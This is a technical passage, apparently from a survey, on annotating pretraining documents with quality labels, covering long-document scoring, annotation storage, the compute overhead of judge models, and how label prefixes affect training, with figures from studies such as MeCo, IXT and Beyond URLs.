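Some annotator models cannot process a long document in one piece. QuRater was trained on extracts of at most 512 tokens, so Wettig and colleagues split longer texts into segments of up to that length and averaged the segments' ratings, weighted by length. If a 900-token text has a first segment of 512 tokens rated 1.0 and a second of 388 tokens rated −0.5, its overall rating is about 0.35, which describes neither segment well.

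Truncation is simpler, but the model then judges a page only by its opening. NVIDIA's *classifiers.fineweb edu* documents a similar educational classifier that reads the whole document by default, with a setting for the number of characters to read. The propella-1 models accept up to about 64,000 tokens. A marker at the end of a document can show that an earlier program cut it short, and under the rubric such a document should not be treated as incomplete.

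When a model is conditioned on quality labels, splitting a document can leave its later parts without a label. Cui and colleagues pretrain on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, so a program that splits a longer document has to copy the label to every part. Copying assumes that the quality is even throughout. Scoring each part separately would avoid this assumption, although a middle chapter may look worse without the book's introduction.

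Regressors always return a number, which a program can round to the nearest level. Language models can return text in the wrong format, which is why IXT needs retries. Idahl and colleagues avoid retries by using software that, at each step, allows only tokens that keep the JSON valid. This guarantees a permitted value for every property, though the value may still be wrong.

If a judge refuses or fails to produce valid output more often for harmful or unusual texts, discarding the documents it couldn't label changes the composition of the corpus. A developer who wants the model to learn from bad examples would do better to label those documents another way, as Idahl and colleagues did.

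### Storing and updating the annotations

Annotations are usually best stored beside the text rather than in it. *Essential-Web v1.0* stores them as columns in a table, so a user can write a short query to select, for example, chemistry pages with high reasoning depth. Idahl and colleagues released over three billion annotations without the documents. Each record includes the document's identifier from the original dataset, so users can match it to their own copy of the text.

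For conditioning, the training program can add the quality label as a prefix when it loads each document. The same files can then be used for a run with labels, a baseline without them, or a run with differently worded labels. Storing the original decimal score also lets a developer change the cut-offs without running the annotator again. The text has to stay the same, though, because the old label may no longer fit if someone removes comments or rewrites a page after annotation.

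Changing the rubric or the judge means repeating all three stages, which are scoring the sample, training a small annotator and running it over the corpus. NVIDIA's documentation page *fineweb edu* describes a classifier trained on the same text samples as FineWeb-Edu's regressor, but with scores from Mixtral 8x22B.

The annotator's design determines how much work it takes to add a new property. With JQL, a developer who has stored the embeddings only needs to train and run a new head. With propella-1, the developer has to fine-tune the model further and run all of it over the corpus again. Idahl and colleagues spent about two weeks revising their rubric, including several pilot rounds, before finalizing it.

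Cui and colleagues suggest periodic re-annotation as future work for another reason, which is that distinctions useful early in training may become less informative as the model improves. Re-annotation could also cause confusion, because a label such as [medium] would be attached to different documents after the model had learned its earlier meaning.

### What small annotators lose

A regressor can replace the judge in the label version of IXT but not in the critique version, because it outputs only a number. A small language model could learn to write critiques the way propella-1 learned to write JSON. It would take longer per document because it would have to write more, and a format check could not verify that a critique fits its document.

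Small annotators also copy their judge's consistent errors. Unlike random errors, these do not cancel out with more data. This may explain the bias toward Wikipedia-style pages in the three small annotators that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested.

### From filtering to prefixes

Researchers built most of these pipelines for filtering, which needs only one reliable boundary between scores, whereas quality labels need every boundary to be reliable, which is considerably harder. Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Tucano 2 Cool*, measured the difference for a Portuguese corpus. Qwen2.5-32B scored 700,000 documents for educational quality on five levels, and several small annotators learned to predict its scores. The best reached an F1 of 0.79 when the scores were reduced to two classes, but only 0.57 on average over the five levels. F1 counts a prediction that is one level off as a complete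 error, so some of these mistakes may be minor.

Wrong labels make a prefix less informative. Suppose a judge would label 10% of a corpus [high]. A small annotator finds 60% of these documents and wrongly labels 5% of the others [high]. It then labels 10.5% of the corpus [high], but the judge would not give that label to about 43% of those documents. A model trained on them would learn a much weaker association between the label and the best writing.

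The top label is the one users are most likely to request and the hardest to predict. Only 11 of the about 450,000 pages in FineWeb-Edu's annotated data had a score of 5, and all 11 were in JQL's human study. Training on squared error makes the label even harder to predict. Suppose a group of pages look alike to the embedding model, and the judge gave 95% of them a 3 and the rest a 5. The best prediction for all of them is the average, 3.1, which rounds to 3, so none of them is labelled 5. This does not harm a filter with a threshold of 3.

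Ali and colleagues trained a second set of heads on samples with many more pages scored 4 or 5, which should help with rare levels. Percentile cut-offs, like those in IXT's pairwise procedure, would also give every label enough examples.

Without such cut-offs, most documents in a web corpus would share a few low labels, and a prefix shared by most documents provides little information about any of them. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a project on filtering web data, FineWeb keeps 1.3 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens at a threshold of 3, and 5.4 trillion at a threshold of 2. About 64% of the tokens are therefore in documents with a rounded score of 0 or 1, and another 27% are in documents with a score of 2.

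Finer scales may be more useful, but the evidence is mixed. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan et al.) found that quality scores used as prefixes did not noticeably speed up training. *Beyond URLs* (Fan et al.) found that prefixes with fine-grained metadata, including quality scores, worked better than coarse ones. With the fine-grained prefixes, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match the performance of 100 billion tokens of plain next-token training. Coarse prefixes also helped in that study, so the finer scale cannot be the only reason the two papers' results differ.

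Scoring documents on several properties can reveal faults that a single score misses. Idahl and colleagues examined 10,000 documents from each of five quality tiers in Nemotron-CC, a web corpus from NVIDIA, and found some in the top tier that were mostly marketing or contained little information. A filter can easily combine such properties, because each one narrows the selection, but putting them all in a prefix is harder. The main labels in *Essential-Web v1.0* occur in 14.1 million combinations, averaging about 1,700 documents each. A model might still learn the effect of each property separately, but users would have to choose a value for every property.

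## What annotation adds to training compute

A judge has to process every document it labels, which takes compute that a developer could use for more training. Researchers usually measure compute in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or multiplication, but they do not always include annotation in their totals. *Search From the Start* (2026), on pretraining models to search, reports about 2,240 GPU-hours for its larger set of runs, excluding annotation (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour). Cui and colleagues include annotation in all their compute comparisons.

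### The accounting rule

When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ FLOPs per token. Training needs about $6N$, because the program also has to work out how to adjust every parameter. Suppose a developer trains a model with $N$ parameters on $T$ tokens, using labels from a judge with $N_J$ parameters that processes $T_J$ tokens. The total is

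$$C = 6NT + 2N_J T_J$$

For plain next-token training, the second term is zero. Dividing the second term by the first gives the overhead ratio, the compute that annotation adds as a share of training:

$$r = \frac{2N_J T_J}{6NT} = \frac{N_J T_J}{3NT}$$

If the judge is as large as the model and each processes the same text once, annotation adds a third to training compute. $T_J$ includes both the judge's input and its output, and $T$ counts a document each time the model trains on it.

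### A worked example

Cui and colleagues trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters on about 106 billion tokens of the Dolmino mixture. At roughly 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, this takes $6 \times 7.5 \times 10^9 \times 106.2 \times 10^9$, or about $4.8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs.

One version used subset annotation, which labels only some sources and leaves the rest without a prefix. The labelled sources were Crane Math, with 5.9 billion tokens, and its companion Crane Code, with 10.5 billion. In another version, the whole mixture was labelled.

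The compute that annotation adds depends on whether one counts all of the judge's parameters or only the active ones. Qwen, the Alibaba team that developed Qwen3-30B-A3B, reports 30.5 billion parameters in total and 3.3 billion active. Counting only the active parameters, running the judge on the subset's 16.4 billion tokens takes about $1.1 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, which adds about 2% to training compute. Running it on the full corpus adds about 15%. Counting all the parameters raises these figures to 21% for the subset and 136% for the full corpus.

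Cui and colleagues do not state which count they use. The active count is the better measure of arithmetic, because the other parameters are not used to process a given token. It also fits their description of subset annotation as using "a small fraction of training FLOPs", a phrase that would understate 21%.

The overhead is 15% if the judge reads every source in full. However, the training run uses only about a third of the Common Crawl source and leaves out parts of three others. Labelling only the documents the run would use, about 85 billion tokens, would lower the overhead to about 12%.

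### The judge's own writing

These figures leave out the judge's reasoning, scores and explanations. Cui and colleagues include the "generated critiques and scores" in $T_J$, but do not give their length or mention the reasoning. Judging by the annotated documents they print, the scores and explanations take roughly 200 to 400 tokens.

A model's reasoning can take many more tokens than its visible output. *EpiLens* (2026), a tool that classifies epidemiology papers, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reasons before it answers. An average call produced about 150 tokens of visible output and about 1,200 tokens of reasoning.

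Suppose a document has 1,000 tokens, the judge reasons for 1,200, and its scores and explanations take 300. The judge then processes 2,500 tokens instead of 1,000, and every overhead figure rises by the same factor:

| Judge tokens per document | Subset, active parameters | Whole mixture, active parameters | Subset, all parameters | Whole mixture, all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (reading only) | 2% | 15% | 21% | 136% |
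| 1,300 (with scores and explanations) | 3% | 19% | 27% | 176% |
| 2,500 (with reasoning as well) | 6% | 37% | 52% | 339% |

The overhead is higher for short documents because the judge's output does not shrink in proportion. If the average document had 500 tokens and the judge still wrote 1,500, the overhead for the subset would be 9%, calculated with active parameters. The rubric also adds several hundred tokens to each request, but it never changes, so software can process it once and reuse the result.

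Pairwise comparison takes far more compute, because the judge reads each example seven times. Cui and colleagues tried it on an SFT set of 611,243 sequences of up to 32,768 tokens, or about 20 billion tokens if the sequences are nearly full. They trained on 1.2 million such sequences. By the accounting rule, reading the set once adds about 7% to the training compute and reading it seven times adds about 52%, not counting the compute the judge uses to write its analysis of each pair. Pairwise labels raised the benchmark average by 0.7 points over rubric labels.

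### Why writing takes longer than reading

The rule counts the same compute for a token whether the judge reads it or writes it, but writing a token takes longer. A GPU can process all the tokens of a document at once, whereas it has to generate output one token at a time and fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each one. Processing many documents together lets each fetch serve more tokens, but the GPU still does less arithmetic per second when the judge writes than when it reads.

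*Essential-Web v1.0* measures how output length affects annotation speed. Its model with 0.5 billion parameters annotated 5.1 documents per second on one GPU when it wrote 791 tokens per document, and 50.9 per second when a condensed format cut the output to 51 tokens. Documents in this corpus average about 1,000 tokens, so the shorter output reduced the FLOPs per document by at most 40%, while the speed rose tenfold.

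Using a smaller model increased speed less than the rule would predict. The 0.5-billion-parameter model has 1/64 as many parameters as the 32-billion-parameter judge it replaced, but with the same prompt and output format it was only 3.6 times as fast. Essential AI also tested a version that outputs its labels without generating any text, and it was 2.7 times as fast as the configuration they chose.

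### Annotation in GPU-hours

Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 80 billion tokens in 3,905 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. At the same FLOPs per GPU-hour, the worked example would take about 4,900 GPU-hours, or 46 per billion training tokens.

Idahl and colleagues report that their propella-1 model with 4 billion parameters annotates 27 documents per second on one H100, so a million documents take 10.3 GPU-hours. For each document, the model reads about 1,860 tokens, including the prompt, and writes about 140. On 3,936 of the older A100 GPUs, it annotated about 500 million documents in roughly 3.5 hours, which is almost exactly the same rate per GPU as they measured on a single A100.

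Hugging Face's web article *FineWeb* reports that scoring all 15 trillion tokens of the corpus for FineWeb-Edu took 6,000 H100 GPU-hours. In the same project, training 192 small models to compare crawls took ten times as many GPU-hours. Essential AI used 512 AMD MI300X GPUs for about a week, or about 90,000 GPU-hours, to label 24 trillion tokens.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani et al., 2026) used Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a close relative of the IXT judge that answers without long reasoning, to write tags such as topic and location for every paragraph of a 60-billion-token corpus. This took about three days on eight H100s, or 576 GPU-hours. Pretraining the paper's largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, on 50 billion tokens took two days on the same hardware, so annotation used one and a half times as many GPU-hours as training. With active parameters,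 the accounting rule puts reading the text once at only 53% of training compute. Part of the gap probably comes from the short paragraphs, since each needs its own prompt and tags.

Converted to a common unit, the costs are:

| Annotator | Output | GPU-hours per billion tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu regressor | One number per document | 0.4 |
| Essential-Web's model, 0.5B | About 51 tokens per document | 4 |
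| propella-1, 4B | About 140 tokens per document | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct (Springer and colleagues) | Tags for every paragraph | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (*Essential-Web v1.0*) | About 791 tokens per document | 195 |

The two rows from *Essential-Web v1.0* are for MI300X GPUs and the others are for H100s, so small differences between the two groups mean little. At 10 GPU-hours per billion tokens, labelling the subset in the worked example would take about 160 GPU-hours, or 3% of the training time. Labelling the whole mixture would take about 1,060 GPU-hours, or 22%. The rule gives similar figures, 3% and 19%, for a judge that writes 300 tokens without reasoning first.

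The rule is probably too optimistic for a judge that reasons at length. Even the 0.5-billion-parameter model needed about 54 GPU-hours per billion tokens when it wrote 791 tokens per document, more than training the 7.5-billion-parameter model on the same text takes. At that speed, labelling the subset would add about 18% to the training time, which would offset only part of the efficiency gains of up to 2.8 times that Cui and colleagues report. But labelling the whole mixture would take longer than training the model.

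Using a small annotator avoids most of this compute, but preparing one takes some too. Essential AI first had its 32-billion-parameter judge label a sample of 104.6 million documents. At the speed they measured, one pass takes about 21,000 GPU-hours, and they made two. They then fine-tuned the small model on 82 billion tokens, but found that 12 billion would have given similar agreement. Idahl and colleagues needed only a few hours on four H100s to fine-tune each of their models.

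### What spreads the cost

A developer annotates the documents once, however often the model trains on them. Cui and colleagues continued some runs on Crane Math for up to 16 epochs, or passes through the data. Counting the judge's active parameters, reading the corpus adds 15% to the compute of one epoch but less than 1% to that of 16. The relative overhead rises when a run stops early. If the Dolmino run stopped a quarter of the way through and the developer had already labelled the whole subset, the reading alone would add 9% to training compute instead of 2%.

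The size of the trained model matters just as much. If the judge reads the whole corpus and training passes through it once, $T_J$ equals $T$ and the ratio becomes $N_J / 3N$, whatever the size of the corpus. A judge with 3.3 billion active parameters then adds 110% to training compute for a model with 1 billion parameters, 15% for one with 7.5 billion, and 1.6% for one with 70 billion. This assumes that the same judge is good enough for the larger models. If the developer scales the judge in proportion to the model, the ratio stays constant.

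Springer and colleagues also point out that several models can share one set of annotations, and they used theirs for models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters. But the two smaller models needed so little training that annotation still used more compute than training all three, at 576 GPU-hours against an estimated 470. In IXT, a single run of the judge produces both the labels and the critiques, so a developer can try both versions without annotating again.

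The annotation compute attributed to each model also depends on what a developer counts. *It's All Training* (2026), a project that trains models on a fully synthetic corpus, divides the 6,145 GPU-hours used to produce the final corpus among four models, which gives about 1,540 for each. All the project's jobs, including training and exploratory work, took 16,044 GPU-hours. A quality-labelling project similarly uses compute for development when it tests rubrics and discards early annotations, but the accounting rule covers only the final annotation run.

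### Costs that recur

The prefix adds training compute in every epoch. A label such as [medium-high] takes only a few tokens, but a critique of one or two sentences may take 50, which adds 5% to the compute for training on a 1,000-token document. For the 7.5-billion-parameter model, the critique adds about a third as much compute in each epoch as the judge uses to read the document, so the two are about equal after three epochs.

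If the developer keeps the total number of training tokens fixed, a longer annotation prefix leaves fewer tokens for document text. Springer and colleagues compared their models with the total fixed. In *Search From the Start*, a model with 1.4 billion parameters processed 44 billion tokens, of which only 28.2 billion were document text. All 44 billion of the baseline's tokens were document text.

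Choosing a prefix to use with a trained model also takes compute, which the accounting rule leaves out. For models trained on critiques, Cui and colleagues tried 27 prefixes for mathematics, 23 for code, or all 50 for the general mixture, and repeated the search for each checkpoint. HumanEval has 164 problems, and they generated 20 answers to each, so testing 50 prefixes requires 164,000 answers. At about 400 tokens per answer, this takes roughly $10^{18}$ FLOPs, or 0.02% of the training compute in the worked example. Once the developer has chosen a prefix, each request needs only a few dozen extra tokens. Trying all 50 prefixes on every new prompt would take about 50 times as much compute per answer.

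## How labelled documents are trained on, and what a label can teach

Once a document has a label, the training step is almost the same as in plain next-token training. For a prefix $c$ with tokens $c_1, \dots, c_m$ in front of a document $x$ with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(c_i \mid c_{<i}) \; - \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid c, x_{<t})$$

where $c_{<i}$ and $x_{<t}$ are the tokens that come earlier. The first sum trains the model to predict the prefix before it has read any of the document. The second trains it to predict the document with the prefix in its context, and this is how it learns what a label means.

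### Choices in adding the prefix

Cui and colleagues write their labels as ordinary text. The tokens in [medium-high] already have a meaning from other documents, and the label resembles both [medium] and [high], but the same characters can appear by accident in a web page or a user's prompt. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues instead added two special tokens to the vocabulary to mark the start and end of the prefix, and put ordinary text between them. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. The markers alone did not change the average score on nine benchmarks, which was 46.7 both for a model trained with nothing between them and for the plain baseline.

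The wording of a prefix seems to matter little for learning. Gao and colleagues replaced each web address with a random string that was the same for every document from that site, and their model averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks with either version, so a consistent sign that certain documents belong together was enough. The wording still matters to users, who have to choose a label later.

Developers can also mask the prefix by dropping the first sum from the loss, so that the model still reads the prefix but does not train to predict it. Gao and colleagues mask it because training on it slightly lowered benchmark scores in their preliminary experiments. Cui and colleagues keep the first sum in pretraining so that the model can learn how the feedback relates to the document. This reason is unconvincing because the model learns that relation from the second sum, which masking does not affect.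 The prefix comes before the document, so the first sum can only teach the model which prefixes are common.

Whether to include the label in the loss hardly matters when the label is short, since a label with five possible values adds very little to the loss of a long document. It matters more for a 50-token critique, because part of the training then goes to predicting what a judge will write about a document the model has not yet seen. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a model with 196 billion parameters, describes a compromise. The developers kept the loss on the prefix for about the first 3.8 trillion tokens and then masked it, assuming the model had learned to use the prefix by then.

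The label can also come after the document. The chain rule of probability shows how the two orders are related:

$$\log p(c) + \log p(x \mid c) = \log p(x) + \log p(c \mid x)$$

If the label comes before the document, the model learns to write text that fits a given grade. Putting the label after the document teaches the model to grade text, while it predicts the document itself exactly as in plain next-token training. Users then cannot use a label to request text of a particular grade, but a prompt without a label still matches how the model was trained.

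Fan and colleagues tested both positions in *Beyond URLs*, with the same model size and corpus as before. Coarse quality scores gave a benchmark average of 47.1 when placed after the document and 46.6 when placed before it. Fine-grained scores gave 46.8 after it and 47.3 before it. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict fine-grained scores specialises too much in that task. But the low average for fine-grained scores after the document comes mostly from one benchmark, Social IQA, where the model scored 36.5 and the baseline 41.5. If the model had matched the baseline on that benchmark, its average would have been 47.3.

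Most projects give a whole document one label, although Korbak and colleagues labelled single sentences and lines of code. When a document was longer than a training sequence, Fan and colleagues repeated the prefix at the start of each part. Training programs usually pack several short documents into one sequence. Unless the program prevents it, the model can then attend to the labels of earlier, unrelated documents when it predicts a later one. Gao and colleagues prevented this by blocking attention between documents, which also made training 25% faster for a model with 1.6 billion parameters.

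### Training for use without a label

A model that always sees a prefix in training can do badly without one. Gao and colleagues trained a model with a web address before every document, and it averaged 50.3 when tested without addresses, compared with 55.7 for plain next-token training. Leaving the address off a random 10% of the data raised the average to 56.4, and leaving it off all documents in the last 10% of training, which they call a cool-down, raised it to 56.7.

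Their method is called MeCo, for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". The cool-down continues the same run with the same learning-rate schedule but without the prefixes. Cool-downs lasting 10% to 20% of training worked best. Fan and colleagues prefer to drop 10% of labels at random, because every checkpoint saved during training can then work without a label. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, left the prefix off half of their examples.

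In Introspective Training (IXT), Cui and colleagues took models already trained on 95 billion tokens without labels and trained them further on mathematics and code. This earlier training may be why the models did about as well as the plain baseline in unconditioned use (with no label), and did not collapse as the model trained only with web addresses did.

Subset annotation also leaves much of the training text without a prefix. On the Dolmino mixture, Cui and colleagues got an average of 53.2 with labels on every source and 53.1 with labels on only 15% of the data, in both cases for models that were given a label when used. Full labelling scored much higher on GSM8K (68.5 to 41.2), but subset annotation had the higher average on the other seven benchmarks (54.7 to 51.1).

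Cui and colleagues think the GSM8K result is so high because the mixture contains that benchmark's training questions, and labelling them strengthens the association for similar test questions. They also consider quality labels noisier on sources such as Common Crawl. If they are right on both points, subset annotation is the better choice, and it also requires fewer labels. But if only the best mathematics and code sources carry labels, a missing label becomes a sign that the text comes from somewhere else, and a user who omits the label may steer the model away from those sources.

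In SFT, an example conversation can open with a system message containing general instructions. Cui and colleagues put the label in this message, so one label covers the whole conversation. Because their SFT loss leaves out the system message, the model learns to use the label but not to predict it.

### What a label does to the model's predictions

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a label on a model that has learned its training data perfectly:

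$$p(x \mid c) = p(x)\,\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of a text when no label is given, $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the judge gives this text the label $c$, and $p(c)$ is the share of all documents with that label. A label makes a text more probable if the judge is more likely to give that label to this text than to the average text. For example, a text that the judge is twice as likely as average to label [high] becomes twice as probable given that label.

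Suppose the judge is deterministic, so that it always gives the same text the same label. Then $p(c \mid x)$ is either 1 or 0. Texts with other labels become impossible, and the probability of every text with the right label is multiplied by $1/p(c)$. About 3.5% of SwallowCode has the label [high], so the label makes each of those documents about 29 times as probable. On a logarithmic scale, the shift is $\ln(1/0.035)$, or about 3.4 nats. (A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, equal to about 1.44 bits.)

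The label boosts all [high] documents equally, so it does not favour the best of them. It also cannot produce text of a quality that the training data lack. For a perfect learner, prompting with [high] would give the same result as filtering, which means training only on the [high] documents. Any advantage over filtering has to come from what a real model learns from the other documents.

The same rule applies to each next token $z$ after a text $h$:

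$$p(z \mid h, c) = p(z \mid h)\,\frac{p(c \mid h, z)}{p(c \mid h)}$$

Given a label, a token becomes more probable if it makes that label more likely. Most tokens barely change how likely the label is, because a page is no more likely to be good when it continues "in spite" with "of". A few tokens change it much more, such as those in the first step of a proof or in a wrong number.

Over a whole document, the logarithms of these fractions add up to the same total as before, which is 3.4 nats for a [high] document in SwallowCode, whatever its length. A prompt that already looks good accounts for part of that total. If it raises the probability of [high] from 3.5% to 50%, the label can add only $\ln 2$, or 0.7 nats, to the log-probability of the rest of the document. A label is therefore most useful when the prompt gives little indication of quality.

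A shift of 0.7 nats can still be large in practice. Suppose a model without a label solves a certain problem half the time, and the judge gave [high] only to correct solutions. With the label, a perfect learner would solve it every time.

Real judges are less reliable. If the judge gave [high] to 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones, the label would multiply the odds of a correct solution by four, from 1:1 to 4:1, so the model would be right 80% of the time. If the judge looked only at presentation and gave [high] equally often to both, the label would improve presentation and leave accuracy at 50%.

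### Why a label barely lowers the loss

The most that a label can reduce the loss of a perfect predictor, averaged over all documents, is the information in the label itself. This is its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c) \log_2 p(c)$$

With five labels, $H$ is at most $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits per document, reached only when all five are equally common. The percentile cut-offs in Cui and colleagues' pairwise procedure give the labels shares of 10%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 15%, so $H$ is 2.23 bits.

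A label carries very little information compared with a document. The baseline of Gao and colleagues had a perplexity of 13.2 on held-out text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the loss was 2.58 nats per token, or about 2,580 nats for a document of 1,000 tokens. A perfect five-level label saves at most 1.6 nats of that, or 0.06%. This would lower the perplexity from 13.2 to about 13.18, a change too small to notice on a training curve.

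The training curves in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* fit this calculation. Quality scores left the training loss almost unchanged, and only full web addresses lowered it visibly. An address contains much more information than a score, and its last part often summarises the page, so the model can predict some of the text by copying from the address.

However, the calculation applies only to a predictor that has nothing left to learn. A real model sees a limited amount of text, and a label might help it learn more from each document. For example, the label might keep habits learned from careless writing from interfering with those learned from careful writing. Gao and colleagues offer two hypotheses about how web addresses might help. A model may learn which sources are useful and give them priority, or it may organise what it learns better when it can tell the groups apart. Their result with random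 strings shows that the names need not be readable, but it fits both hypotheses, because a model could also learn that a particular string marks useful pages.

Testing a label-trained model without labels is a good way to check whether labels made it learn faster. A perfect predictor trained with labels that were occasionally dropped would, when given no label, make the same predictions as one trained without labels at all. So if a label-trained model does better than the plain baseline when given no label, the gain must come from how it learned.

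### Experiments with the label removed

MeCo produced such a gain with web addresses. After training on 160 billion tokens, its 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7, one point more than the plain baseline. The baseline needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average, so MeCo used a third less data. When both were trained on the same amount of data, MeCo's perplexity was slightly worse than the baseline's, at 13.3 against 13.2. MeCo also helped at four model sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and on three corpora, although Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

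Fan and colleagues tried to reproduce MeCo and found no gain. Their version scored 46.7 when each test question came with five solved examples, the same as the plain baseline. It scored 46.2 without examples, which was below the baseline. They point to differences in the data, the model and the evaluation software. Their own method, which used full addresses and random dropout, improved on the baseline, scoring 47.8 with five examples.

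Neither result says much about quality labels, because a web address also reveals a page's source and often its topic. *Beyond URLs* is more relevant, since it tests quality scores directly. The averages below are for unconditioned use with five solved examples:

| Prefix in training | Average on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Quality score, coarse scale | 46.6 |
| Quality score, fine scale | 47.3 |
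| Topic and format, from fixed lists | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, described freely | 47.3 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Five new tokens, the same for every document | 47.1 |

FineWeb-Edu leaves out pages with a rounded score below 3, so the coarse scale has only the values 3, 4 and 5. The fine scale is the original decimal score multiplied by ten and rounded down, which gives about 25 values. The model trained with fine scores matched the baseline with 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion.

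The coarse result is identical to the one in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* on every benchmark, so the two papers appear to report the same run and do not contradict each other.

The difference between the scales calls for caution, because the poor result for coarse scores comes from one benchmark, CommonsenseQA. The model scored 41.0 on it, against 45.1 for the baseline, but was ahead on the other eight benchmarks, by 47.3 to 46.9. Leaving out a benchmark after seeing the results is not a fair test, but it shows that there is little evidence that coarse scores are useless. Fan and colleagues also averaged three runs only for the prefixes that beat the baseline.

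The experiment also cannot show whether labels help a model learn from a mixture of good and bad text, because FineWeb-Edu is already filtered by the same score used for the labels. The labels therefore only separate acceptable pages from better ones. A coarse scale might do much better on unfiltered web pages.

The last row of the table makes the gain from fine quality scores harder to interpret. Training with five tokens that never change, and so contain no information about a document, raised the average by 0.4 points, two thirds of that gain. Fan and colleagues found that the model attends to these tokens differently depending on a document's quality, and concluded that it creates something like its own quality label.

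This is possible, but attention is weak evidence for it. In the models trained with web addresses, most of the attention to the address went to "https://", and a model trained with only that part as its prefix scored 46.6. The extra tokens may help for some other reason, such as giving the model more positions to store intermediate results. If so, part of the gain from fine scores might have the same cause.

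Combining useful prefixes did not add their gains. A model trained with both web addresses and fine quality scores learned faster at first, but by the end it only matched the plain baseline and did worse than models trained with either prefix alone. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, the model trained with addresses and coarse scores averaged only 46.1. Fan and colleagues suggest that the two prefixes group documents in conflicting ways. Extra information can't harm a perfect predictor, so the problem must be in how the model learns. A developer who already uses web addresses cannot assume that adding quality labels will help.

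Fan and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict a document's quality, topic or author from the language model's internal state after the model had read up to 100 tokens. The classifiers did worst with the plain model on all three tasks. Training with a prefix therefore seems to make a model's internal state reflect more clearly what kind of text it is reading, even when the prefix is absent.

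### Short prompts

Higuchi and colleagues found a drawback that appears only when the prompt is short. They used artificial languages so they knew exactly what the prefix revealed. A sequence in these languages grows from a single starting symbol in five steps. At each step, a fixed choice between two sets of rules determines how symbols expand, which makes 32 possible grammars. The prefix contained none, one, three or all five of the choices.

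Without a prefix at use, all the models had almost exactly the same next-token loss. With the prefix supplied, the loss was much lower for the models trained with it. Higuchi and colleagues then gave each model the beginning of a sequence, without a prefix, and measured how often it completed the sequence without breaking the rules:

| Choices shown in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
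|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

The models trained with three or five choices failed almost completely on five-token prompts. With ten tokens, the model trained with all five choices scored 74%, compared with 83% for the plain model. With 25 or 50 tokens, the five-choice model roughly matched the plain model, and the models trained with one or three choices did slightly better.

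To explain this, Higuchi and colleagues split the prediction of a continuation $y$ from a prompt $x$ into two parts, where $j$ stands for the information in the prefix:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_j p(j \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, j)$$

The model has to infer $j$ from the prompt and then use it to continue the text. Training with a prefix gives the model practice at the second task but less at the first, because the prefix often already provides $j$. A long prompt makes $j$ easy to infer, so the extra practice at continuing the text can help. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states support this explanation. After five tokens, they could not identify the grammar better than chance in the models trained with three or five choices, but by 50 to 100 tokens the gap in accuracy between these models and the plain model had mostly closed.

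Models with the same loss can differ by 80 percentage points in accuracy, which is harder to explain. This may be partly because one wrong symbol makes a whole sequence count as a failure, so the test exaggerates small differences. The test is also crude for very short prompts, since even the plain model never succeeded when prompted with a single token.

Results on real text show the same pattern, but the effect is much smaller. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, coarse quality scores lowered the average from 46.7 to 45.8 when questions came without solved examples, and only to 46.6 when they came with five. Web addresses raised the average by 0.2 points without examples and by 1.1 with them. A model trained with quality labels may therefore perform worst when a user asks a short question without a label. Supplying the label with the question avoids this, because the model no longer has to infer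 it.

In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) separated the effect of a prefix in training from its effect at use. Their prefixes gave the web address, country and continent of news articles. They asked questions whose answers depend on the country, and counted how often a model correctly changed its preference when the country in the prompt changed. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in 21.4% of cases when trained without such prefixes, and in 24.1% when trained with them. Neither model could do so without the country in the prompt.

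Most of the effect therefore came from stating the country when the model was used, and training added 2.8 points. In tests on held-out text, supplying the prefix at use also seemed to help more than training with it alone. But a country's name is easier to understand than a judge's grade, so training may matter more for quality labels.

### A prefix in a large model

StepFun used document prefixes to train Step 3.5 Flash, which is much larger than the models in these experiments and was trained on about 17.6 trillion tokens before its later stages. Each prefix states the type of content, such as code, book or paper, as well as the language, domain and source. StepFun adopted the prefixes because earlier research had found that they make training more efficient. StepFun's report doesn't show how much they helped, since its controlled comparisons of model design concern attention rather than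 the prefixes.

StepFun also graded its web pages for quality, using six small scoring models together to sort them into five tiers, from Low to High, with nearly the same names as the labels in IXT. The developers discarded the two lowest tiers and sampled more heavily from the higher ones, but the prefix they describe does not include the grade.

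## Which label to give the model at use

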